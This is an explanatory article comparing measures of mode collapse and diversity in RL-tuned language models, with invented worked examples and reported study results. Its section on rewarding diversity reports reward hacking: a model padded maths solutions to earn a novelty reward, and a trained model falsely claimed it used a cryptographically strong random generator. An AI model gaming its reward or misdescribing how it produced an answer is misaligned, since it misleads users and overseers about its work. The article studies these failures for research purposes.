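The indices can also count mistakes as variety. In one of the GPT-2 settings, the effective number of words at order 2 ended at about 36 per cent of its starting value, and perplexity rose 12-fold. In another, it ended at about 42 per cent, which suggests a milder collapse, but perplexity rose 37-fold.

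### False alarms

Some prompts have one right answer, and a policy that learns it becomes more concentrated. Suppose a model names Paris as the capital of France 60 per cent of the time and each of four other cities 10 per cent of the time. After training, it names Paris 98 per cent of the time and each of the others 0.5 per cent. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.40 to 0.78, although the only change is that the model makes fewer mistakes.

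Removing bad answers has the same effect on open questions. If a policy uses five openings equally often, three helpful and two rude, and tuning removes the rude ones, the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.40 over all five openings but stays at 0 over the three helpful ones. Computing the index over acceptable answers only, as ModeBench does with correct solutions, prevents this false alarm. The same restriction reversed the ranking of tuned and untuned models in Shypula and colleagues' study of valid programs.

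The choice of sample and classifier can make the indices falsely indicate collapse or miss it. Drawing fewer replies from the later checkpoint makes it look more concentrated, and a classifier that splits the dominant style into variants can make a collapsed policy look varied.

### What should the shares be compared with?

Inequality indices measure departure from equal shares, which are the wrong ideal for most prompts. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, sorts tasks by whether variation helps or harms. Factual questions and safety rules need consistent answers, while creative work and the portrayal of social groups need varied ones. Some prompts need both, such as a question about managing severe chronic pain, where answers should be consistent about drug interactions and always avoid dangerous doses but offer a wide choice of treatments. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations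 of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also notes that mode collapse can be beneficial or harmful.

Equal shares can be wrong even when every answer is acceptable. Suppose 90 per cent of people would answer yes to a survey question and 10 per cent would answer no. A policy that answers in the same proportions has a Gini coefficient of 0.40, while one that says yes half the time has a coefficient of 0. The first policy is better if the aim is to represent the population.

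One solution is to compute the KL divergence of the policy's shares from a chosen target. If the target is the population's shares, the divergence is 0 nats for the policy that imitates the population and 0.51 for the even one. *The Divergence Index* uses this approach, with a target that can be a theoretical ideal, an earlier state of the same distribution or an average of the data. If the target is equal shares, the divergence is the Theil index.

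Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare concentration directly by dividing the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, a higher ratio means mode collapse, and a lower ratio means the model's answers are too varied.

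Four instruction-tuned models answered questions from three opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so they repeated themselves much more than people in those groups agreed with one another. After fine-tuning on at least about 3,000 human answers, all four had median ratios between 0.9 and 1.1 on every survey.

For programming problems, the comparison used the average similarity of the programs' structure instead of exact matches. By this measure, the two Qwen models started out more varied than human programmers, with one ratio as low as 0.74. A monitor that treated every gain in variety as an improvement would have rated those models higher as they moved further from the human level.

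A model can have a ratio of 1 and still answer differently from people. If people choose three options 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time and the model chooses them 10, 20 and 70 per cent of the time, the ratio is exactly 1, but the KL divergence is 1.17 nats. However, a model very close to the human distribution must also have nearly the right concentration, because Skobelev and colleagues prove that the two matching probabilities differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence of the human distribution from the model's.

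Human answers are a sensible target when the model is supposed to represent people, but they are expensive to collect. The base model's answers are easier to obtain and suitable for measuring what tuning has changed. But they include the base model's mistakes and biases, so a tuned model that departs from them may have improved.

Sometimes the right target depends on values. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for love stories about a nurse, and by default the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. The right share of male nurses could be half, the share in the profession, or something else. Rios-Sialer argues that diversity has meaning only relative to a context, which the people concerned should specify.

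### Herding among model agents

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, used the Gini coefficient in an experiment where they controlled the cause of concentration. Each simulated agent picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents chose independently. Under weak influence, agents saw how many recommendations each song had so far. Under strong influence, they also saw the most recommended songs listed first.

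| Condition | Average Gini coefficient, 13 models |
|---|---|
| Independent choices | 0.446 |
| Weak influence | 0.706 |
| Strong influence | 0.794 |

The coefficient was higher than in the independent condition for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and for all 13 under strong influence. The index therefore detected concentration here, helped by a fixed list of songs and equal sample sizes. However, the models' weights never changed, so the experiment does not test the index on a policy narrowed by training.

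The coefficient's absolute level would have been misleading, because the models' choices were already much more concentrated than people's before any influence. In the human experiment that Hashemi and colleagues used as a benchmark, the coefficient for independent choices was only 0.187. They therefore compared each population with its own independent baseline.

The Gini coefficient does not distinguish between two groups of agents that are equally unequal but favour entirely different songs, so the study used KL divergence from the independent choices as its primary measure of how far popularity had shifted. It added 0.5 to every song's count to keep the divergence finite when a song had no independent recommendations. The choice of measure affected the findings. Strong influence produced a larger KL divergence than weak influence in 12 of the 13 models, but a higher Gini coefficient in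 only 9, which was not a statistically significant difference.

### Six measures compared

| Measure | What it needs | What it misses | Can developers track it during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | A fixed list of styles and many replies per prompt | Which style leads, and narrowing inside a style | Yes, but it is badly biased with few replies |
| Theil index | A fixed list of styles and many replies per prompt | Which style leads, and narrowing inside a style | Yes, with a correction for small samples |
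| Simpson concentration | A rule for deciding whether two replies share a style | Loss of rare styles | Yes, with as few as two replies per prompt |
| Token entropy | The model's next-token probabilities | One idea in many wordings | Yes, at almost no extra cost |
| Embedding distance | An encoder | The number of styles, and differences the encoder ignores | Yes, with one encoder call per reply |
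| Vendi Score | A similarity for every pair of replies | Which style leads, and differences the similarity ignores | Yes, but it cannot exceed the number of replies |

Average embedding distance can be almost the same for very different policies. It is 0.495 for the earlier example of a hundred equally common, half-similar styles, and 0.50 for a policy that divides its replies equally between two unrelated styles.

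### When reward, quality and KL all look healthy

Developers usually monitor reward, KL divergence from the reference policy and the quality of individual responses. Bajaj (2026) argues in *Evaluation Blindness* that all three can look normal during a collapse. Reward rises, KL levels off, and each response scores well because the few that remain are good. Bajaj did not measure this, but cites a study of deployed systems in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while output diversity fell 6.5-fold.

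*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports an example from a baseline experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was tuned with GRPO and a learned reward model. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 31.9 to 48.7 per cent, while the number of meaningfully different responses in ten fell from 5.28 to 2.08. The percentage of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9 to 92.8, so a check on wording would have missed the collapse too.

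*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to watch for a shrinking spread of rewards and rapid growth in KL. Both are weak signals of collapse. If a policy produces sixteen different correct solutions to a mathematics problem, they all earn the same reward, so the spread is zero even though the policy has not collapsed. A policy that always uses one style can still have a wide spread if it uses that style well on some attempts and badly on others.

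A complete collapse from two equally common styles to one adds only 0.69 nats to KL, which would be easy to overlook in a run whose total KL is 20 nats, mostly from changes in wording. To detect the collapse, developers would have to sample several responses to a fixed set of prompts at each checkpoint and sort them by style.

### Three checkpoints

The example below uses invented figures to track a language model's replies to one request for advice during training. The reward model scores lists of options highest, followed by recommendations, sympathy, questions and anecdotes.

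| | Before training | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of options | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Recommendation | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sympathy | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Question | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Anecdote | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Effective number of styles, order 1 | 4.69 | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reward-ranked index | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| KL from the first checkpoint (nats) | 0 | 0.22 | 0.57 |

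The effective number shows how much variety the policy has lost by the midpoint, in easily interpreted units. The Gini coefficient confirms the loss but adds little information, because the list of styles is fixed and the change is large.

The reward-ranked index adds information about the cause of the concentration. It barely rises in the first half of training, while the Gini coefficient more than doubles. The policy has concentrated on sympathy, which was already its most common opening but ranks only third by reward. An analyst might suspect that training was reinforcing the opening the policy sampled most often.

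In the second half, lists replace sympathy as the dominant opening. The effective number and the Gini coefficient stay the same because the same five shares are redistributed among the styles. The reward-ranked index rises to 0.50, equal to the Gini coefficient, which means that the styles' shares now follow the order of their rewards exactly. The KL divergence also changes, but it doesn't show whether the new dominant style has a higher reward.

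None of these figures shows whether the change is good. The result may be what the developers wanted if lists suit this request much better than the other openings, but it reveals a fault in the reward model if that model simply gives bullet points higher scores. Someone has to read the replies to find out which is the case.

### Rewarding the index itself

Developers could go beyond monitoring and reward variety directly. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* proposes DARLING, a method that has the model write eight responses to each prompt and sorts them into classes by meaning. A response's diversity score is the fraction of the other responses that fall in a different class from its own. DARLING scales this score to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the quality reward.

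DARLING's diversity score is closely related to Simpson concentration. If two of four jokes rely on the same pun, those two score 2/3 and the others score 1. The average, 0.83, equals 1 minus the pair estimate of Simpson concentration. DARLING therefore rewards a quality-weighted version of 1 minus that index.

After training with DARLING, the 8-billion-parameter model's count of different responses was 5.49, slightly higher than before training, and its win rate reached 55.2 per cent. The count probably makes DARLING look better than it is, because the classifiers used for the reward and for the counting were trained on the same human annotations. The mathematics results don't have this problem. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with DARLING solved 61.0 per cent of problems at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 53.4 per cent when trained with GRPO.

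Policies can also exploit a diversity reward. When the researchers rewarded new four-word sequences, the mathematics model padded its solutions. Its average accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5 per cent, compared with 23.4 per cent for ordinary GRPO.

Some of DARLING's sample outputs suggest a similar problem. When asked to pick a number, a 70-billion-parameter model chose 53 all four times before training. After training it gave 53, 73, 67 and 53, but three of the four answers included the almost certainly false claim that it had used a cryptographically strong random number generator. When asked for one place to buy a wallet, with no explanation, the trained model named three different shops in four answers and explained every choice. Longer answers contain more differences for the classifier to detect, so the reward may encourage padding.

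Multiplying diversity by reward also brings back the problem that rewards have no natural zero. Suppose seven of eight responses correctly name Paris and each earn a reward of 3, while one names Lyon and earns 0.2. Each Paris response has a diversity score of 1/7 and the Lyon response has a score of 1, so the products are 0.43 for Paris and 0.2 for Lyon. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the reward model's preferences unchanged but makes the products 0.57 and 1.2, so training would then favour the wrong answer. The researchers also tried standardising quality and diversity and adding them, which avoids this dependence on the constant. With this method, the 8-billion-parameter model still gave 5.23 different responses in ten.

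Once training rewards an index, a good score no longer shows that the policy's outputs are varied, because the policy may have learned to produce outputs that only the classifier counts as varied. Developers would need a second measure that is not used in the reward and uses a different classifier or human readers.
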